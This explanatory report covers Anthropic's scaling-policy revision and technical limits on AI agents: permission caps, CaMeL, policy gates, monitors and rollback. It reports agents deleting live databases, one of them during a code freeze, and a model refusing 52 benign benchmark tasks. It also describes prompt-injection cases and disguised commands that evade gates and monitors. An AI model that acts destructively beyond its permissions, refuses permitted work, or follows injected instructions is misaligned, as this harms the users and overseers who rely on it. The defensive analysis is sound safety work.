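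One reason was the ambiguous evidence, which did little to persuade governments or competitors to act. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company thinks there is an even chance a model has crossed one. If the only consequence is a $20 million monitoring project, the company has little reason to dispute the finding. If the consequence is a year's pause costing $10 billion, it has a strong reason to look for flaws in every test that points to danger. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, felt enormous pressure of this kind at Anthropic to find that models lacked dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company reached any unreasonable conclusions as a result, but he worked there, and outsiders have little way to check.

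Some of the safeguards were also not yet possible. The research organization RAND has defined security levels for protecting model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers even when stealing the weights is a top priority for them. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to reach that sort of security in time without a pause that might last years, or something with a similar effect. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but says this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

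The last reason was competition. Anthropic argued that pausing while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe, because those developers would take the lead and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

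Anthropic had always left itself some room to respond to competitors. The first version of the policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a competitor had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

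Under version 3, Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. But it now only recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop theft by states. Anthropic will adopt such security itself if others do, or if it has a clear lead. In return, it promised to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

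### Was it a broken promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agreed that the old policy was unworkable. He thought Anthropic should never have published it and did not want the company to pause merely because the policy called for it. But he objected to how Anthropic had used the promise. Employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company, and some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. In his view, Anthropic and its staff benefited from being believed, so people should hold the company responsible for breaking its word even if that was the right decision.

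Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise thanks Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to break the old policy, but argues that the company broke important promises that people had relied on. Mowshowitz now treats everything in the policy as a statement of intent. One of the post's arguments applies to threshold policies generally. Many people in AI safety accepted continued development partly because companies had agreed to stop under stated conditions. If a company can remove those conditions when they become inconvenient, those people got very little in return for accepting it.

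Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic created the impression of a firm commitment, and takes significant responsibility for the change. But he argues that the policy was always a first attempt that the company could revise. He says AI changes so quickly that a rigid promise can force a company to do something expensive that barely reduces risk, or to neglect something more useful. He also argues that a company that paused alone before it could show others the danger might look foolish and encourage its competitors. He expects more from goals that are ambitious but achievable, because managers and staff would be embarrassed to miss them.

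Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the main thing enforcing the old promises. Karnofsky treats the angry reaction as a sign that people read too much into the policy, but if nobody is entitled to be angry, little remains to make a company keep its word. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3, concedes part of this. He thinks staff, himself included, showed poor judgment in presenting the early policy as so firm. He also found that writing precise thresholds years in advance was extremely hard, a problem even for a company that means to keep its promises.

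Chris Painter of METR worried about losing a definite trigger, because danger could then grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Painter did welcome the risk reports and the public roadmap.

Williams and Freund viewed the change rather negatively at first, but more positively by the end. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, so they thought removing the promise did less harm than it seemed to. They preferred an honest account of what the company would do to a commitment it would not keep, and noted that its existing safeguards stayed in place. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and might give others an excuse to weaken their own policies. The company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggested firmer promises it could have made without giving up much, such as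 a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability.

Events since February support some of these arguments. OpenAI did not use version 3 as an excuse to ignore its own rule about Critical models, at least in August. Anthropic published a detailed second risk report and met one of its goals early, though a company that picks achievable goals is likely to meet some of them.

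The November declaration fits Karnofsky's claim that milder consequences make it easier to be candid, because Anthropic announced a crossing before any existing model had met the threshold. But Anthropic also had other reasons to be open, because it was about to sell shares to the public and METR had just published its findings. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) contrasted those findings with Amodei's call for a slower pace. Being candid is also easier when a threshold requires little of the company.

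### Would a law have worked better?

Some of these failures come from using thresholds, and others from a company's ability to rewrite its own promises. One way to separate the two causes is to imagine that a legislature had copied Anthropic's 2025 policy into law and had an independent agency enforce it.

The agency would have had the same unclear biology results. For AI research, it would have had to decide whether an estimate of 1.97, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.9, counted as less than two. It could require the developer to prove that a model is safe, so that unclear results would count against the developer, but this would not improve the evidence.

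The law would probably not have covered Mythos Preview either, because Anthropic had not made hacking a formal category. It would also have specified little about the strictest safeguards, since Anthropic had left its higher levels largely undefined and OpenAI worked out much of what Critical required only once Astra was close to it. Legislators writing several years ahead would hardly have known more than the developers. Any rule that pairs a future ability with a future safeguard has these problems, whether a legislature or a developer writes it.

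A law would do more to reduce competitive pressure. It would bind every developer in the country, so a company that paused would not lose its customers to a domestic competitor, although foreign competitors could carry on. Requiring SL5 would not make it possible, but a government could offer the help from its security agencies that RAND thinks is necessary. The government could also decide that a pause of several years was too expensive, but that decision would be public and made by people who did not own shares in the company.

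Companies would still be under pressure not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. That pressure might increase, because they could no longer soften the consequences by changing their policies. An independent agency could make the finding instead. METR's work at Anthropic is a partial example, since its researchers publicly disagreed with the company about the July models. But Anthropic limited their access and decided which evidence they could publish. An agency with legal powers could demand the data, though it would still need staff who understood it.

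A law would most clearly help with one of these failures, by making it harder for a company to rewrite its promise. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of the revisions may have been improvements, and a policy for such a new technology has to change. A legislature can also weaken a law, but it has to vote in public, and the companies bound by the law can only lobby for the change.

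Voluntary promises held in some of these cases. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place when the cost was reasonable, and OpenAI delayed Astra when the delay was only weeks. Anthropic withdrew the promise that might have stopped its development for years, and did so before any model triggered it. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the burden on the company would explain all three decisions. If it does, voluntary thresholds are least dependable at the highest capability levels, where the required safeguards are most burdensome.

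## How do limits on permissions protect whatever a model can do?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions in 2025 and 2026 all depended on what a model could do. A company that limits an agent's permissions can cap some kinds of loss without knowing what the model can do.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its small bills. The payment software, which the agent can't change, accepts the agent's payments only to 20 approved payees, up to a total of $500 a day. The agent can therefore send at most $15,000 over 30 days. This limit applies equally to a weak model that might pay an invoice twice and a very capable model with bad aims that might waste all the money. The company can work out its greatest possible loss from payments without evaluating the model or forecasting what the next one will do.

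### The argument and its premises

If a boundary allows only a certain set of actions, the harm done through it can't exceed the harm of the worst combination of actions in that set. Let *S* be all the sequences of actions that the boundary allows over some period, and let *h*(*s*) be the harm that a sequence *s* would cause. A model *M* ends up carrying out one of these sequences, so

harm(*M*) ≤ the largest value of *h*(*s*) for any *s* in *S*.

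The right-hand side doesn't depend on *M*. A more capable model may find the worst sequence more reliably, but it can't make that sequence any worse.

The argument needs three premises. Enforcement has to be complete, so that every action passes through the check and the agent can't alter it. The company also has to know which actions the boundary allows, and how much harm those actions could do at worst. Each premise can fail for ordinary reasons:

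- **Complete enforcement.** If the agent can also use a saved password for the company's online banking, the cap covers only one of two routes to the money.
- **A known set of actions.** If the cap resets at midnight, a 30-day period that starts at noon touches 31 calendar dates, and the maximum is $15,500. If the agent can add payees, the list of 20 limits nothing.
- **Known worst cases.** Suppose each payment carries a reference of up to 140 characters, and there is no minimum payment. The agent could make 50,000 one-cent payments a day and send a payee 7 million characters of private data. The company could prevent this by fixing the wording of the reference, but only if somebody thinks of it.

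The cap also does nothing about bills that the agent fails to pay, and one missed insurance premium could cost far more than $500.

A program can perfectly enforce a bad rule. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions before they happen, states that it does not guarantee that a policy is correct or complete, or that the action it checks reflects what will happen in the real world. The bounding argument is nearly a tautology once its premises hold, so most of the difficulty is in making them true.

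### Complete mediation and the confused deputy

Computer security researchers had names for much of this by 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder called the first premise complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. They were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval. If the company removes a payee at 10 a.m. but the software uses the previous day's list until midnight, the agent can still pay that payee for 14 hours.

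They also recommended refusing anything not expressly permitted. Engineers now call the list of permitted things an allowlist. A mistake in an allowlist tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something harmful through and may go unnoticed for years. Least privilege keeps the allowlist short. It also limits damage and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone suspects misuse.

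A program can still do harm with permissions it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also collected statistics about its own use, so the engineers had given it permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote it.

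The compiler had the right to change the billing file even though the user did not. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from both the user and the system, with no way to keep the two apart. A narrower permission, covering only the statistics file, would have protected the billing records, but a user could then have named the statistics file instead. In Hardy's solution, the user gives the compiler a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would not have a token for it.

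An AI agent that reads email is easy to confuse in the same way, because it has its user's authority and takes in text from anybody who writes to the user. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a document, email or web page, hoping an agent will follow them. One of the 20 approved payees could put a line in an invoice telling the agent to send $500 every day. The cap still limits the loss to $15,000, but the agent's permissions allow every one of those payments.

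### Narrow permissions for AI agents

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) applies least privilege to a hospital agent that helps with diagnosis. The agent can read health records but can't change them. Its access key works only for restricted medical sources and data without patients' identities, and the agent can reach only listed network addresses. A clinician must approve any change it proposes to a patient's treatment.

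Permissions can also be limited in time. An ordinary password allows everything its account can do until someone cancels it. In *AgentCap* (2026), a fixed program checks each call an agent tries to make to a tool, such as a payment service. If the program approves the call, it issues a short-lived, digitally signed permission for one kind of action on one resource, in one session, with a limited number of uses. A separate gateway checks the signature before forwarding the call to the tool.

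In *Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture*, Xiang (2026) gives the example of a payment permission that works once, for an amount up to 500, and expires after 120 seconds. Xiang also keeps the set of possible permissions small enough for people to inspect. Five kinds of resource, five operations and four levels of scope make at most 100 combinations, and people maintain a table of which ones each type of task needs. The design treats everything the model produces as possibly hostile. Xiang states the assumptions the protection relies on, including that nobody can forge a permission or get around the permission check.

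A narrow permission is not enough if an attacker controls the details of a permitted action. In *AgentCap*'s example, an agent whose job includes making transfers reads a planted transaction record containing an instruction to send money to the attacker. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) blocks a risky tool until certain facts are established, such as a confirmed recipient. The confirmation has to come from the user or from verified records, because an attacker could write a false one in an email.

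### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a design meant to keep the text an agent reads from controlling what the agent does. It uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs code step by step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts work together. Suppose a user writes, "Pay the invoice that the cleaning company emailed today."

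1. A *privileged* model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and pays the cleaning company.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the email. It stores the text in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount.
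4. The interpreter labels the amount as untrusted, because it came from the email. Anything the program calculates from the amount gets the same label.
5. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks it against security policies. One policy might require that the payee come from the user's request, and another that the amount be no more than $500.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction for the agent to send the customer list to a stranger. The program has no step that does this, and the model that reads the instruction has no tools to carry it out. The labels address Hardy's problem because the interpreter can use them to separate what came from the user from what came from the email.

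The hidden text can still give a false amount, and if it turns an $80 bill into a $480 one, the payment passes both policies. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same weakness in simpler designs that fix the plan in advance. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a new action, but it can rewrite an email the agent was going to send anyway. If the privileged model wrote a program with branches, hidden text can also influence which branch runs.

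*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the guarantee mathematically: if a value passes the test for being trusted, no change to the untrusted data could have altered it. In one of its examples, an agent takes a recipient's address from an email and writes the subject and body itself. The address is labeled untrusted, while a policy guarantees that the hidden text did not influence the subject or body. The proof assumes that the labels are correct, but CaMeL's actual interpreter misses some indirect influences.

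CaMeL mainly protects against outsiders, since the privileged model still writes the plan. If that model were misaligned, it could include a harmful payment in the plan from the start, and only the security policies could stop it. Xiang's design, by contrast, treats the model that interprets the request as untrusted.

### CaMeL's results and its cost in usefulness

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, with prompt injections planted in the data. In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) ran CaMeL on it with five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with five other models, dividing each task among several agents and using no security policies.

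| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without CaMeL → with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without CaMeL → with it | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 44.3% → 0% | 66.6% → 32.2% | Zhang and Lu |
| GPT-4o | 46.7% → 0% | 70.9% → 33.9% | Zhang and Lu |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.8% → 0.2% | 67.7% → 36.7% | Zhang and Lu |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.2% → 0.5% | 73.0% → 52.0% | Zhang and Lu |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.3% → 0% | 90.1% → 43.5% | Zhang and Lu |
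| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0% | 27.8% → 13.4% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 86.6% → 73.2% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0% | 69.1% → 53.6% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

With CaMeL, attackers succeeded about half a percent of the time or less, whichever model ran the agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports another run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, every successful attack under CaMeL came from one agent passing untrusted text to another as if it were a user's instruction. An ordinary single-agent setup doesn't have this gap.

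Most models completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL. GPT-4.1 completed about half as many as it did without CaMeL, and in the *SecureClaw* run the agent completed 29 of 97. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but these later results don't support that for most models.

Newer models seem to lose less performance with CaMeL. GPT-5.5's score fell by 13 percentage points on AgentDojo and by about five on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks even when they contained no attack, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, its success rate fell only from 91% to 84%. But Kimi K2.5 lost 47 points despite having the best score of all ten models without CaMeL, so a capable model does not always work well with it.

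Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens an email and finds it needs another document can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model planned for that possibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer screen. The privileged model must then write the whole plan, including branches for what might appear, before any model looks at the screen.

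Zhang and Lu also tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions in websites and documents. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the five models. It also blocked every attack, but this is easy for a system that completes no tasks. Zhang and Lu were promoting a rival system, so they had a reason to choose a benchmark on which CaMeL does badly. *ToolFence* (2026) notes that CaMeL is also slower, because it has to write a program, run it, sometimes rewrite it after errors, and make extra calls to the quarantined model.

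No attack in this test succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL lowered the model's score by 13 points with no measured security benefit. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because AgentDojo's attacks are a fixed set, and participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested. Whether CaMeL is worth using then depends on how much damage one successful attack could do. A company might reasonably skip it for an agent that can lose at most $15,000 but require it for one with access to all the company's money.

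### Separating the model from the program that acts

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) borrows the accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. In its design, a planner drafts an action, and a fixed program called the policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the records.

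Jing tested the design on 313 cases, including legitimate work, openly dangerous commands, and disguised ones. The figures below are for 117 disguised commands that could have run.

| Protection | Disguised dangerous commands that got through |
|---|---|
| None; the agent's commands run directly | 98.3% |
| A gate that inspects the text of commands | 43.6% |
| The full four-part design | 30.8% |
| The full design plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

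(A sandbox confines a program to certain files and operations.)

The gate has to recognize a dangerous command, which can be written in many ways. The sandbox checks what the command tries to access, so the command's wording matters much less. This may be why the sandbox stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past every other defense. But when Jing reran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, one deleted a file that should have been out of reach.

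The design also blocked six of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), all because the gate allowed work in some folders that the sandbox didn't. Better configuration could probably prevent many of these failures, unlike those caused by CaMeL's fixed plans.

An approval has to apply to exactly what the executor will run. An early version of Jing's gate approved only a description of the action, so an attacker could swap the file after approval. In two of seven tests, the swapped file deleted a decoy. Jing then tied each approval to the exact contents of the file, and none of the seven swapped files ran. Jing found this flaw and three others by running attacks, after design reviews had missed all four.

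### Is the protection the same for every model?

Jing argues that the gate's decision doesn't depend on the model, because the gate receives no information about which model proposed an action. The design guarantees this for any given action, but different models propose different actions, so they may not be equally safe behind the gate. Jing did not test the whole system with different models planning the actions.

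By Jing's figures, nine of the 117 disguised commands got through the gate. An agent that picks one at random has a 7.7% chance of success. If it can try 20 different ones without anyone intervening, the chance that at least one gets through is about 83%. An agent skilled enough to guess which disguises work may need only one attempt. The gate treats each command identically in all three cases, but a more capable agent gets much more past it. The bound still holds in a sense, because *S* includes everything the gate lets through, but *S* is larger than its designer thinks.

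The AgentDojo results are better evidence that protection can stay nearly constant across models. Attack success across the ten models ranged from zero to 51% without CaMeL and from zero to about 0.5% with it. However, the attacks were fixed texts, so the results show little about an attacker who studies CaMeL to find gaps. The tests also covered hijacking by outsiders, not a model with bad aims.

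The worst case under a correctly enforced limit is the same for every model, but the likely loss still depends on the model. In the payments example, a careful model might waste nothing in a month, a careless one $300, and a hostile one the full $15,000.

### Instructions, training and monitors

Telling a model not to do dangerous things is simpler than limiting its permissions, but it was unreliable in Jing's tests. Jing told three models to get explicit approval before any dangerous action and gave each the same 150 cases five times. The models permitted 78% of the dangerous operations. That count is strict, because Jing treats a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent might approve its own request. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer to a repeated case only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

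Training affects a model more deeply than an instruction does, but *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out that teaching a model to refuse works best when the harm is in the text it writes, such as a recipe for a poison. The same command to delete a record may be routine or disastrous, depending on whether the user authorized it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) adds that the text a model receives has no unforgeable mark of its source. Training can make a model better at guessing which text is an instruction from its user, but can't guarantee that it guesses right.

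A monitor, whether a person or another model, also has to judge what it sees. Xiang's system combines fixed checks with parts that interpret meaning, which allows a rough comparison. None of 10,000 attempts got around the fixed checks. The parts that interpret meaning failed to stop 3.9% of attempts to divert the agent from its task and missed about 15% of veiled threats in the agent's messages. These are different tests, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they fit the general pattern that fixed checks are more reliable than judgment.

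Relying on a model's judgment can preserve much more of an agent's usefulness. Zhang and Lu's system, ATrust, uses a small trained model to decide which parts of a web page or email the task needs. With GPT-4o, ATrust completed 63% of the AgentDyn tasks, while CaMeL completed none, and 4.4% of attacks on ATrust succeeded. But in tests with GPT-4o mini, attacks aimed at the trained model's judgment raised the success rate from 3.6% to as much as 12.1%.

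Suppose the company in the payments example drops its cap and relies on a monitor to protect a $2 million account. If the monitor catches 99% of thefts, one attempt to take everything has an expected loss of $20,000. If a better model can disguise the theft so that the monitor catches only 90%, the expected loss is $200,000. In both cases, the company could lose the full $2 million. With the cap, the agent could take at most $15,000 a month, however well it disguised the theft. This comparison somewhat overstates the cap's advantage, because the monitored agent can pay large bills, while the capped agent leaves them to a person. Raising the cap to $5,000 a day would let the agent pay more of them, but would also raise the maximum loss to $150,000 a month.

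The company can also add a monitor to check payments within the cap. If the agent gets one attempt a day and the monitor catches nine in ten fraudulent payments, a hostile agent would take about $1,500 in a month on average. The monitor lowers the likely loss, while the cap still limits the worst case. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) recommends combining training, a check before each action, a sandbox and later review, because each covers gaps in the others. A sandbox alone, for instance, would let an agent use the files it can access in ways nobody authorized.

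A permission check can't distinguish a good use of a permission from a bad one if the two look identical. An agent that pays an approved cleaning company $500 for work the company never did is within every limit in the example. Somebody has to know whether the offices were cleaned to catch that payment.

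## How far does reversibility limit harm?

If the company in the payments example learns that the cleaners never came, it can ask for its $500 back. It might get a refund the same week, spend three months arguing, or get nothing because the cleaning company has closed. The cap limited how much the agent could pay, but whether the loss lasts depends on how reversible the payment was.

An action is reversible if somebody can undo its effects within a known time and at a known cost. *POLAR* (2026), a system for preventing risky actions by agents, starts from a simpler definition used in automated planning research, in which an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. This leaves out time and cost, which often matter most. A hospital that recovers its patient records after three weeks has restored the database, but patients have still missed treatment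 in the meantime. It also matters who has to do the work of undoing the effects. A company that fixes its agent's mistake by asking 10,000 customers to re-enter their details has left most of that work to them.

| Action | What somebody can restore | Time and cost | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a software setting | The old setting | Seconds, if a log recorded the old value | Reversible |
| Deleting a file that has a separate backup | The file as it was at the last backup | Minutes; the owner loses any later edits | Reversible |
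| Sending a payment | The money, if the bank or the recipient cooperates | Days to months; staff time, and sometimes the whole sum | Reversible at a cost |
| Emailing a wrong price to 5,000 customers | Most customers' understanding of the price | Hours; the company may have to honor some orders | Reversible at a cost |
| Leaking a password | Control of the account, but not anything an intruder has already copied | Minutes to change the password | Partly reversible |
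| Leaking medical records | Nothing | Patients bear the harm | Irreversible |

Whether an action is reversible can depend on its setting. Deleting a file is irreversible if the backup is empty, and a bank transfer is usually easier to recover than a cryptocurrency payment.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course partway through a task, distinguishes the agent's context (the text it is working from) from the outside world. Software can always roll back the context by deleting the later text, but it can only partly roll back the world. The theory leaves out elapsed time because nobody can recover it. That is reasonable when deciding what to roll back, but a safeguard also has to limit the harm done while people wait for the repair.

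### Snapshots and backups

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment, and rolling back replaces the current state with that copy. If agents can't alter the copy, rollback protects about equally well against clumsy and brilliant ones, since a skilled agent can't delete a file any more thoroughly than an unskilled one.

Even a rollback that works perfectly can erase correct work. If employees make 50 correct changes an hour to the same database as the agent, going back six hours erases 300 of them. The company could instead undo only the agent's changes, but this gets difficult once employees have built on them.

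In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, stored the backups on the same volume as the live data and let a single command delete both without confirmation. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data.

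The loss may not have been permanent. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, although a full reconstruction would probably take weeks. But PocketOS could not have planned on that help, which came after its founder's complaint had started to attract millions of views. It did not know in advance whether recovery was possible or how long it would take, so its backups gave much less protection than the word "backup" suggests.

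DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, had a better outcome after a Claude Code agent deleted its live database while trying to clean up duplicates the agent had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after the user, Grigorev, upgraded to a plan with faster support, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Grigorev then added backups in more places, began testing daily that they could restore the data, and turned on deletion protection. None of these measures changed the agent, so they should work just as well with a different model.

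In both cases, the backup's location and permissions mattered more than its existence, because a backup that the agent's login can delete is at risk along with the original files.

### Effects outside the snapshot

A snapshot can restore only what its owner controls. If an agent has sent a payment or booked a flight, somebody has to offset it with a new action, which engineers call a compensating action. In 1987, database researchers proposed having one ready for each step of a long transaction, an arrangement they called a saga. *POLAR* describes several systems that apply the idea to AI agents. One of them, SagaLLM, writes the compensating actions while planning the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car would cancel the hotel and then the flight, though the airline might still keep $150.

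*POLAR* works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a person can inspect them and refuse an action that cannot be undone. Any such plan still relies on other people's systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that another recovery system, Planarian, can undo remote changes only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

Rollback can also cause new damage. Suppose an agent asks a bank to send a supplier $500, and the connection drops before the bank replies. If software restores a checkpoint from before the payment and the agent tries again, the supplier may receive $1,000. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, retrying is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed or if a repeated request has no further effect. A bank can prevent a duplicate payment by giving each payment a unique number and ignoring repeat requests with that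 number.

The agent's memory can cause the opposite error. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that an agent's memory of its surroundings may be out of date after a rollback. An agent might fail to recreate a file that the rollback removed because its notes still list the file as created.

### What experiments have measured

The best available experiment on rollback, *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), concerns honest mistakes. Its system records an agent's context and working files together at each decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it can return to an earlier checkpoint of its choice and keep a short note about what went wrong.

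The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only which requirement it had failed first. Without rollback, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments and GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7%. Both models did better with AgentRewind than with any of the alternatives, including starting over with notes from earlier attempts.

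In one alternative, a separate safety model reviewed each action before it ran and rejected those it classified as unsafe. GPT-5.4 did markedly worse with this review than without it, while the smaller model did about the same. On these tasks, at least, letting the agent make mistakes and go back was more useful than trying to prevent them.

But the experiment measured completed work, not prevented harm. The agent also decided when to go back, and a hostile agent would have no reason to do so. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder, so it can't undo network requests or anything an outside service has done.

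Research on undoing those outside effects is scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works, about 6%, offer any form of rollback. Some of those 27 only correct a stored fact or repair a half-finished task, and works that can undo a completed payment or deletion are rarer still.

### Delays and gradual release

Delaying an action can make it reversible for a while. When an agent asks to delete customer records, for example, the system could hide them at once but destroy them only after seven days. Anyone who notices a mistake within the week can cancel the deletion. The system can also hold payments until the next afternoon, or keep software changes in a test copy until somebody moves them to the live system. The drawback is that correct actions are delayed too, so a supplier gets paid later and a customer who asked the company to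 erase personal data waits an extra week.

The agent must not be able to skip the delay. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The system was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems, but evidently nothing blocked the agent's commands.

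Gradual release limits how many people a mistake can reach before anyone notices it. If a company with 100,000 customers gives a change to 1% of them on the first day, a fault that corrupts records affects 1,000 people. The company can then fix those records before releasing the change to more customers. This works well for faults that appear quickly. A billing error that shows up only at the end of the month would reach everyone if the company finished the release in a week.

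### Approval before an action and review after it

A person can approve an agent's action before the agent takes it, which can prevent irreversible harm but makes the agent wait. Reviewing the action afterward lets the agent keep working, but it helps only if someone can still repair the damage.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticizes a risk-management guide from the University of California, Berkeley, for blurring this difference. The guide recommends human checkpoints after an agent has worked unsupervised for a set time or made a set number of calls to other software. If the checkpoint comes after 50 calls and the agent sends out confidential data on the twelfth, the reviewer learns of the leak too late to prevent it. The post promotes its author's own list of controls, but the objection is sound for actions that nobody can undo.

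It also points out that stopping an agent does not stop the other agents it has already given work to. A company would have to stop all of them before rolling back, or those still running might repeat the damage in the restored system.

It is sensible to require approval for irreversible actions and review the rest later. If an agent makes 100 changes an hour and 1% are irreversible, a person has to review only one an hour before it happens. If every change needed approval, the person would have 36 seconds for each and would probably soon stop reading them carefully.

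This division depends on knowing which actions are irreversible. According to TechSpot, the PocketOS deletion should have been a contained error in a test environment. A reviewer who thought the command would affect only the test environment and that the backups were stored elsewhere might reasonably have approved it.

### How speed and slow detection add up

Suppose an agent misunderstands an instruction and makes 100 wrong changes an hour to a company's systems. Someone notices and stops it after six hours, when it has made 600 wrong changes. If the company can undo all of them, the harm is mostly six hours of confusion and the repair work. If 1% are irreversible, six are permanent. An agent ten times as fast would have made 6,000 wrong changes, and 60 would be permanent.

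Now suppose the company keeps backups for only 24 hours, and nobody notices the mistakes for 30 hours. The oldest backup contains the first six hours of mistakes, so backups can't undo the first 600 changes. Another 24 changes, 1% of the later 2,400, are irreversible.

| Changes per hour | Hours until someone notices | Total wrong changes | Too old for the backups | Irreversible among the rest | Permanent |
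|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 600 | 24 | 624 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 240 | 6,240 |

In general, if the agent makes *r* changes an hour, a share *f* of them are irreversible, detection takes *T* hours and backups last *B* hours, then

permanent changes = *r* × *f* × *T* when *T* is at most *B*, and

permanent changes = *r* × (*T* − *B*) + *r* × *f* × *B* when *T* is greater than *B*.

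Making the agent ten times as fast multiplies the permanent damage by ten. If the company takes five times as long to notice the damage, the number of permanent changes rises by a factor of 104, to 624, because some backups have expired by then. Keeping backups for a week would cut that to 30. Limiting the agent's speed would also help, and the company could enforce the limit without knowing what the model can do.

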